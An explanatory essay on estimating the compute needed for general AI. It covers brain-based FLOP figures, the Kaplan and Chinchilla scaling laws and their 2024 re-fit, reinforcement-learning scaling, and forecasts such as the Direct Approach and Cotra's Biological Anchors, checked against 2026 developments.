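The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy. The true figure could be above 100 FLOP per signal if the branches of a neuron do complicated calculations of their own, or below one if much of the activity is redundant.

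Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for the low end. He thinks 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second is more realistic, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for a system with human-level general intelligence. By that bound, one RTX 4090 can do almost enough arithmetic per second. His main reason is that a programmer wouldn't need to imitate neurons one by one. For example, the brain may represent an idea with a random-looking set of active cells, while a computer could use a serial number.

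He supports this by estimating that two passes through GPT-3 take about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas perform in 0.3 seconds, and accomplish a vaguely comparable amount of thinking. Critics answer that this assumes what he needs to show, that a language model of that period had all the capacity that human-level language requires. The objection is fair. GPT-3's language was fluent but its understanding was often poor, so it is hard to say how much of the brain's work it matched.

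Another objection is that graphics chips reach their peak speeds on dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. One critic calculates that filling in the missing connections with zeros and updating them all 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. A computer engineer who works on chips for neural networks gets a similar number, about 7 × 10^16 operations a second, from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second. Both calculations assume the one-to-one copying that Byrnes considers unnecessary.

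| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by number of neurons | 10^12 |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Byrnes, as an upper bound | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 |
| Dense simulation on graphics chips | about 10^17 |

For comparison, a language model with a trillion active parameters generating 91 tokens a second would use about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, excluding attention. The computing speeds in brain-based estimates are therefore no longer unusual, and a single H100's peak speed is close to Carlsmith's central estimate.

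Memory is a more serious constraint, as it is for language models. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes suspects that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because many of them may work together as one connection. In that case, the system would fit on two to thirteen H100s.

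## Predicting the result of a large training run from small ones

Brain-based figures cover only the compute needed to run a finished system, but a neural network must also be trained. Companies can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they first train many small models, fit a curve to the results and project it to the full size. Hoos used the same method to predict the running time of travelling salesman solvers. For a neural network, simple arithmetic gives the compute, and the fitted curve, called a scaling law, predicts the loss.

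### Where the factor of 6 comes from

A layer of a network multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of parameters to get a list of outputs. If the table has p parameters, training on one token takes three steps of equal size:

1. The forward pass takes 2p operations, just as it does when the finished model runs.
2. In the backward pass, the layer receives a signal for each output, which measures how the loss would change if that output changed. It multiplies these signals by the same parameters to produce the signals for the layer before it. That is another 2p.
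3. To find how each parameter should change, the layer multiplies that parameter's input by the signal at its output and adds the result to a running total. That is 2p more.

Adding up all the layers and all the training tokens gives Epoch AI's rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

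The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which adds little to the total unless the training texts are very long. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the rule with a detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed counts ranged from 1 percent below the rule to 10 percent above it.

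### A formula for the loss

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent, and a loss of 1.8 corresponds to 16.5 percent.

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

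L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. Even with unlimited training, a network with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training. The network sees only D tokens and takes a limited number of steps.

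Theory suggests these three parts but doesn't supply the constants. For very simple networks, mathematicians expect α to be one half, and for standard training methods β should be at most one half. The fit gave 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

Researchers have begun to explain the exponents. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and the resulting error falls in proportion to 1/width. If a network's depth grows in step with its width, its parameters grow as the cube of the width, and the theory implies an α of about one third, close to the fitted value. The theory also predicts that this error vanishes, and the power law ends, once the width equals the number of different tokens. Goldstein's *scaling laws* describes a 2026 theory that predicts the data exponent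 from two statistics of the text. Neither theory gives all five constants, so developers still have to fit them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves less compute for data, since D = C/(6N). At the best split, moving 1 percent of the effort from data to parameters gains as much as it loses. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

and combining this with C = 6ND gives

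N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of compute. The part of the loss above E then shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With both exponents near 0.35, halving it takes about 50 times as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split in two ways that don't use the formula. In the first, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of a range of compute budgets. In the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, then fitted a parabola for each budget to find the size with the lowest loss. These methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth of N with compute, and the formula gave 0.46.

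### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found an exponent of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following their law would train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both about 3.2 times. Developers had largely followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

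Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, or roughly 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Part of the gain may come from an improved training method that wasn't used for Gopher. A smaller test at 10^21 FLOP removed that doubt. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the best size under Hoffmann's law, ended with a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion, close to the best size under Kaplan's.

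Part of the disagreement came from what each team counted as a parameter. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embeddings made up about 94 percent of a model with two layers and a width of 128, but only 5 percent of their largest model. From the smaller model to the larger, the counted parameters grew about 3,750-fold while the total grew about 230-fold. Leaving out the embeddings made the best model size appear to grow faster than it did.

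Kaplan also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly, so a line fitted to small models is too steep to extend to large ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested how much of the disagreement these two differences explain. It simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the simulation used Hoffmann's formula.

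Hoffmann and colleagues also blamed the way Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment at each training step. Developers gradually reduce it so that a model settles by the end of its run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all run lengths and read off losses partway through. A run that has not finished its schedule has a higher loss than one planned to end at that point, which distorts the comparison between long and short training.

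### The mistake in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 formula implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself had used 20, in line with the other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published graph, then fitted the formula again.

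| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The re-fit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the mistake arose because their program averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the growth exponent of N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

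The paper introduced further error by printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, a rounding that alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its practical advice on splitting the compute budget still held. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies, however. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better data lowered it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, with correspondingly smaller models.

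### The same laws at 10^26 FLOP

A budget of 10^26 FLOP is about 30,000 times the largest of Hoffmann's fixed budgets. The table gives each law's best split at that budget.

| Law | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 21 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest-loss runs | 0.9 trillion | 19 trillion | 21 |
| Their formula, constants as printed | 0.33 trillion | 50 trillion | 150 |
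| Their formula, unrounded | 0.42 trillion | 39 trillion | 93 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |

Kaplan's team would not have trusted their own row, because they expected their laws to break down at or before roughly 10^24 FLOP. Beyond that point, the laws predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing supply of data could support. The last row is also uncertain, since Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit at this budget.

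A somewhat wrong split wastes little compute. If the re-fit is right, the unrounded 2022 split wastes just under a quarter of the compute. Kaplan's split is much worse, since the best split would reach the same loss with a seventeenth of the compute.

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, regards dividing compute between parameters and data as the core purpose of scaling laws. Estimating the compute needed for general intelligence means using them to predict how much compute will reach a chosen loss, which is harder. The two sets of constants give very different predictions, even with the best split for each set.

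| Target loss | Compute, 2022 constants (unrounded) | Compute, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2.00 | 8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.90 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.85 | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 1.80 | 7 × 10^25 | impossible |

The formulas agree at 10^21 FLOP, where there were many runs to fit. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.85 differ by a factor of more than 600. In the re-fit, a loss of 1.80 is below the floor E, so no amount of compute would reach it.

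The re-fit still leaves the compute estimate uncertain, because E has a standard error of 0.03. Lowering E by that amount, with the other constants fixed, cuts the compute for a loss of 1.85 from 4 × 10^27 to about 10^26 FLOP. Raising it by the same amount increases the compute to about 4 × 10^33 FLOP. The constants would shift together in a proper re-fit, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but still very large. The estimate becomes more sensitive to E as the target loss approaches it, and nobody can measure E directly.

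### How well loss forecasts have done

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the model's final loss on a set of internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, and the actual loss was very close to it. The small models used the same methods as the large one, so the constants were unlikely to change. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

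Predictions have done less well in public tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann's lower-compute runs and used it to predict the higher-compute ones. It concludes that the formula "is not a great predictive model" and that the errors grow with the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs.

*Skaling* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer collections of runs. In one of them, the formula's error on the runs farthest outside the fitted range was about three times its error on runs inside it. A rival formula, in which the effects of size and data depend on each other, did about as well on the distant runs when both formulas were fitted to the full set. When both were fitted to a reduced set, the rival's error on the distant runs was a sixth of the first formula's.

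The fitting method also affects the prediction. The parabola method assumes that loss rises equally fast on both sides of the best model size, which is roughly true only when α and β are similar. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the systematic biases this assumption causes. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) discusses how the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

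Even an accurate forecast of loss can give a poor estimate of compute. The re-fit predicts a loss of 1.88 at 10^26 FLOP, and on the re-fitted curve a 1 percent error in that loss corresponds to a factor of between four and seven in compute. This matters to someone working out the budget for a target loss, though a developer who has already fixed the budget can ignore it.

The formula also assumes that the model reads each token only once. By the re-fit, a run of 10^28 FLOP would need about 155 trillion tokens, and developers may not have that much good text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for repeating data and a term for the benefit of averaging several models. With 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, their law gives nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule. They found that their training settings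 were still close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit them, which is encouraging, but a projection to 10^29 FLOP goes far beyond that range.

### From loss to task scores

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee better results on every subject. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

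A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden jump in a score. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. Someone who tested only the weaker models would see scores near zero and might conclude that the task was out of reach. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

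Forecasts made without a scaling law have also been wrong. In 2021, a group of 73 skilled forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored higher than both predictions in March 2022.

Forecasts from small runs can be more accurate when the score is an average over many problems. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that performance measured this way follows a reliable trend. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it also described a reasoning task on which performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

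In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected the losses and task scores of 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, which makes such forecasts easier to check. All of these tests use tasks that small models can at least attempt. An estimate for general intelligence needs forecasts for tasks that no small model can do at all, and small runs provide no curve to extend for those tasks.

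### Scaling fits for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat its successful attempts at tasks, and the compute is still fairly easy to count. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations. Training on that token takes another 6N, as Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, so the total is about 8N. The model may also generate tokens that developers never train it on, and each of these adds 2N.

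The usual measure of progress is a pass rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, so any fitted curve has to level off. It is hard to tell from early results where it will do so. In an invented example, two training methods produce these pass rates:

| Training time, in chip-hours | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 300 | 14% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 59% | 89% |

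Both curves have the form ceiling/(1 + h/C), where C is the training time and h is the time at which the pass rate reaches half its ceiling. The ceiling is 60 percent for method A and 90 percent for method B. With ordinary scatter in the results, nobody could tell the two methods apart after 300 chip-hours.

Projection can still work when the training method is stable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit et al., 2026) used smaller runs to predict the performance of a run scaled up to 100,000 chip-hours. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but it comes from one large run with one carefully chosen recipe. Even if every chip had been an H100 running at its peak speed, the run would have used less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP, under half a percent of 10^26.

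*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Tan et al., 2026) studied how the results of reinforcement learning depend on model size in the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance followed a predictable power law, and larger models learned more from the same compute and data, but this advantage levelled off as the models grew. Linearly extrapolating the gains between small models would therefore underestimate the compute a much larger model needs.

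## Total training estimates for general intelligence and how they have fared

A scaling law predicts the loss that a given amount of training compute will produce. To get a training total for general intelligence, one has to run the law backwards, starting from the loss that a generally intelligent system would have. If L* is that target loss and E is the floor, the compute is

C = (K / (L* − E))^(1/γ)

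where K and γ come from fitted runs. With the constants that Hoffmann's team printed in 2022, K is about 1,070 and γ is about 0.154. Halving the gap above the floor then takes 90 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much. The total therefore depends overwhelmingly on L*, which nobody has measured. Some forecasters derive it from a test of human likeness, and others avoid it by starting from the brain or from a count of parameters.

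### How long a model can pass as human

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" (2023) gets the target loss from a version of the Turing test. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that can go undetected for longer can presumably match a person on longer tasks.

An ideal judge knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. If the next word is twice as likely to come from a person, the odds in favour of a person double. On average, the natural logarithm of the odds moves by L − E per token, which is the same gap that appears in the scaling law. Real readers don't know these probabilities, so they need s times as much text, where s is a "slowdown factor". A judge who decides once the odds reach 10 to 1 needs about

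s × ln 10 / (L − E) tokens

Yuxi Liu applied this formula to GPT-4. If the model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its gap under the 2022 law is about 0.14, and an ideal judge would identify it as a machine after 17 tokens. To estimate s for human judges, Liu used results from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. They were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, with roughly 30 to 50 tokens from each side, which implies an s of 5 to 14. With s at 10, a human judge should need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to identify GPT-4.

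A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many, so the gap has to be 27 times smaller. Shrinking it that much would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute, or 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Assuming GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu estimated the cost at 200 years of the world's economic output and concluded that the first general AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths, with s = 10, and adds the constants from the 2024 re-fit of Hoffmann's data. The figure for a paper differs slightly from Liu's because of rounding.

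| Length of text | Compute, 2022 constants as printed | Compute, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 4,800 tokens (a 4,000-word paper) | 5 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 10,000 tokens | 6 × 10^36 | 1 × 10^34 |

The correction to the fit alone lowers the estimated total for a paper by a factor of 300. Lowering the slowdown factor s from 14 to 5 has an even larger effect, raising the total 800-fold with the 2022 constants. Liu's evidence from the chat game can't distinguish between the two values of s.

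Some readers objected that, although nine orders of magnitude is a lot, hardware keeps getting cheaper, so a cost of 200 years' output at 2023 prices is a poor guide to what could happen over 10 to 40 years.

A more serious problem is that the test measures imitation. A model doesn't need to be indistinguishable from a scientist on paper to do science. Many chatbots have recognisable habits of phrasing, but a model with such habits could still prove a new theorem. Imitation is also not clearly sufficient, since most useful papers report experiments or calculations that somebody had to carry out. At best, the method gives a rough upper limit for work that consists entirely of text.

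### Counting failures

The Survival Game, the test in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, needs no human judge. A system attempts a problem until it succeeds, and its score depends on how many times it failed first.

The test has three levels, and the highest, called Autonomous, requires the number of failures to have a finite average and a finite variance. Suppose the chance of exactly x failures is proportional to x^−a for large x. The average is then finite only if a is above 2, and the variance only if a is above 3. A system can therefore solve most problems after few failures and still miss the top level because a few problems take it an enormous number of attempts.

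In the 2025 tests, AI systems reached the Autonomous level at recognising handwritten digits but were mostly at the lowest level in vision, search, recommendation and language. General language tasks are projected to need a model with 10^26 parameters, 10^14 times as many as a trillion-parameter model. The H100 chips needed to hold the larger model would cost 40 million times Apple's market value.

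The paper also gives a wait of 70 years if Moore's law continues. If capacity doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about 10^14 in 70 years, which would reduce the 5 × 10^15 chips to around 50. Those chips would provide only the memory needed to load the model. Training it at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^54 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, far more than any other estimate here.

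The paper attributes the slow improvement to "criticality", meaning that in many human tasks a slight change in circumstances calls for an entirely different response. A system that imitates known answers without learning the mechanism behind them will keep failing on such tasks. If that diagnosis is right, it also undermines the projection, because systems trained to learn the mechanism would follow a different trend line.

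### Starting from the brain

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long report, usually called Biological Anchors, that became the best-known forecast of this kind. Its central estimates combine the size of the brain with a scaling relation for training data. In simplified form:

training compute ≈ F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, set close to estimates for the brain. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the horizon, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether one attempt went well. If F is 10^16 FLOP and D is 10^14, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, training takes 10^30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, 9 × 10^34 with a horizon of one day, and 3 × 10^37 with a horizon of one year.

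Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she calculated several versions. She added other anchors, including the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, and took a weighted average. In his review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander gives the evolutionary figure as 10^45 FLOP, nearly all of it from nematode worms. He says training compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from the 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3, that gives roughly 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's model put general AI in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040.

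In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and that training would take 10^30 to 10^35 operations. Running such a brain for 20 years would take about 10^29 to 10^30 operations, so most of their training range exceeds the computation in a human upbringing.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" gives a 0.4 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by that year. This is the product of the probabilities of ten steps, such as inventing the algorithms (60 percent), finding a way for machines to learn faster than people (40 percent) and avoiding a derailing war (70 percent). The least likely step, at 16 percent, is getting the running cost low enough. By the paper's estimate of the brain's computation,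 one artificial worker would need at least 100,000 H100s, whereas by Carlsmith's it would need about one. Even if that step were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5 percent, so the paper's conclusion doesn't depend mainly on compute.

### Parameters and automated tasks

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a smaller total in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). He asked how large a language model would have to be to replace people in many remote jobs, optimistically assuming that only size mattered. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the largest model had about half a trillion. Barak judged that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough.

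Training data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model 100 times as large costs 10,000 times as much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, Barak estimated $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. He also expected small error rates to compound over long tasks, so he thought a working system would need new ideas as well as scale.

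Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, replaces the single threshold with a gradual rise. As the effective compute for training and running AI grows, so does the share of work tasks that AI can do, until it reaches 100 percent. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the user sets how much of it full automation requires.

A simplified example shows how much that setting matters. Suppose AI can do 10 percent of tasks at 10^26 effective FLOP and the share rises evenly with the logarithm of compute. At 10^28, AI can do 28 percent of tasks if full automation takes 10^36, or 55 percent if it takes 10^30. GATE can help work out the consequences of such an assumption, including how much companies would invest, but it doesn't determine which assumption is right. It also leaves out the supply and quality of data, and its list of tasks is fixed,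 although new kinds of work might appear.

### The estimates side by side

The table's totals for the Survival Game and Barak use the six-FLOP rule with 20 tokens per parameter. The two rows based on Hoffmann's law use the 2022 constants, and their extrapolation factors start from his team's largest fixed budget.

| Estimate | Size variable | How cost grows | Training total, FLOP | Extrapolation factor |
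|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, 1,000 tokens | length of text that passes as human | length^6.5 | 2 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^8 in compute |
| Liu, a scientific paper | the same | length^6.5 | 4 × 10^34 | 10^13 in compute |
| Survival Game | parameters | parameters squared | 10^54 | 10^14 in parameters, from a trillion |
| Cotra | brain-sized model, length of horizon | F × H × D | about 10^35 | 10^12 in compute, from GPT-3 |
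| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | operations in the brain | no fitted law | 10^30 to 10^35 | 50,000 to 5 billion in compute, from GPT-4 |
| Barak | parameters | parameters squared | 10^28 to 10^30 | 20 to 200 in parameters |
| *GATE* | effective compute | share of tasks rises with compute | set by the user | depends on the setting |

The totals span 26 orders of magnitude, or seven without the Survival Game. For comparison, the successful projection from RSA-240 to RSA-250 covered a factor of about three in compute.

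### What 10^26 FLOP could do by late 2026

All of these totals are far above what developers have used. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, notes that the models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier, and that many used well below that amount. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. These figures cover individual training runs and leave out the many experiments that come first, so developing such a model takes more compute.

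The abilities of these systems are harder to summarise. They have produced major new results in mathematics but are less dependable in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

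*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real ones, have misled forecasters. The length of real task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability. It doesn't show that the larger compute estimates were right, though, because the agents' success rates on real work were also rising quickly.

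Liu's total has fared worst as an estimate of the minimum compute needed. Models trained with a tiny fraction of 4 × 10^34 FLOP have already contributed the main ideas of publishable research, at least in mathematics. They did so by reasoning at length and checking their work, not by imitating the style of a paper more closely. The Direct Approach can still be right as an upper limit.

The Survival Game's projection is harder to test. An agent that completes nearly half of its tasks may still face some on which it would fail almost indefinitely, and those tasks determine whether the variance is finite. But a criterion this strict is a poor measure of a system's usefulness, since people also meet problems they never solve.

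Barak's range is closest to current practice and has the smallest extrapolation factor. Even so, he expected that replacing many remote workers would take at least 100 times the compute of the 2026 Claude models. Whether he was too pessimistic depends on how close those models are to doing such jobs unaided, and OpenAI's figures suggest they are still some way from that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods, and these totals remain unresolved too.

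### The dispute over Cotra's report

By 2026 most forecasters thought that Cotra's original date was too late, but they disagreed about why. Alexander argues that she got one input badly wrong, the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put the rate at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model was more complicated than this, but the effect is similar. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

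Alexander thinks the rest of the report held up well. Progress did come largely from more compute, and one could measure improvements in algorithms as a multiplier on it. The strange anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

He does fault the report for overconfidence. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had noticed that her model used single values for crucial inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

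Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that nobody could get a good number by averaging guesses about something they didn't understand, and that some new method would probably make the calculation irrelevant. According to a LessWrong reply to Alexander defending this criticism, the second claim came true in 2024, when models began to improve by reasoning for longer before answering. Alexander regards this as a modest change in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

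The reply argues more convincingly that combining rough estimates works only if every input is roughly right. In that case, independent errors often partly cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. An economist who averaged growth forecasts from absurd scenarios might also get a sensible figure, but nobody should trust the method. On this view, including the nematodes suggests that the anchors were no longer relevant to the question.

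A commenter who partly sided with Cotra replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. That was a reasonable argument about cost, but reinforcement learning also changed what a given amount of pretraining could lead to, and Cotra's model had no term for this effect.

Alexander better explains the error in the forecast date, since correcting one measurable input removes most of it. But his correction leaves the target of about 10^35 FLOP unchanged, and so far nobody has tested that target. The corrected model's agreement with current opinion about dates is therefore not yet evidence for the anchor. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year multiplies effective compute by 1.5 million, which takes GPT-3's 10^23 to about 10^29 in 2020 terms, a million times below the target. If today's systems are nearly general, Cotra's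 target was far too high, and that error and the one Alexander corrected both made her forecast date too late. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, after another six orders of magnitude of growth, the target will look remarkably accurate.

### Does loss track general ability?

The Direct Approach assumes that a model will be generally capable if and only if its loss is below some threshold. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 are the best public test of this assumption.

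Pachocki's case for it is partly historical. In OpenAI's article, he describes how each large fall in loss brought abilities that nobody had designed. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. He reports the loss as the logarithm of perplexity. A value of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to about 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November.

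Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that in the same record, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This acceleration began while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

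In 2026, the loss on OpenAI's models began falling about 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but the evaluator METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. So a given fall in loss does not reliably produce the same gain in capability.

The table uses the losses and scores that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts for Anthropic. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

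| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
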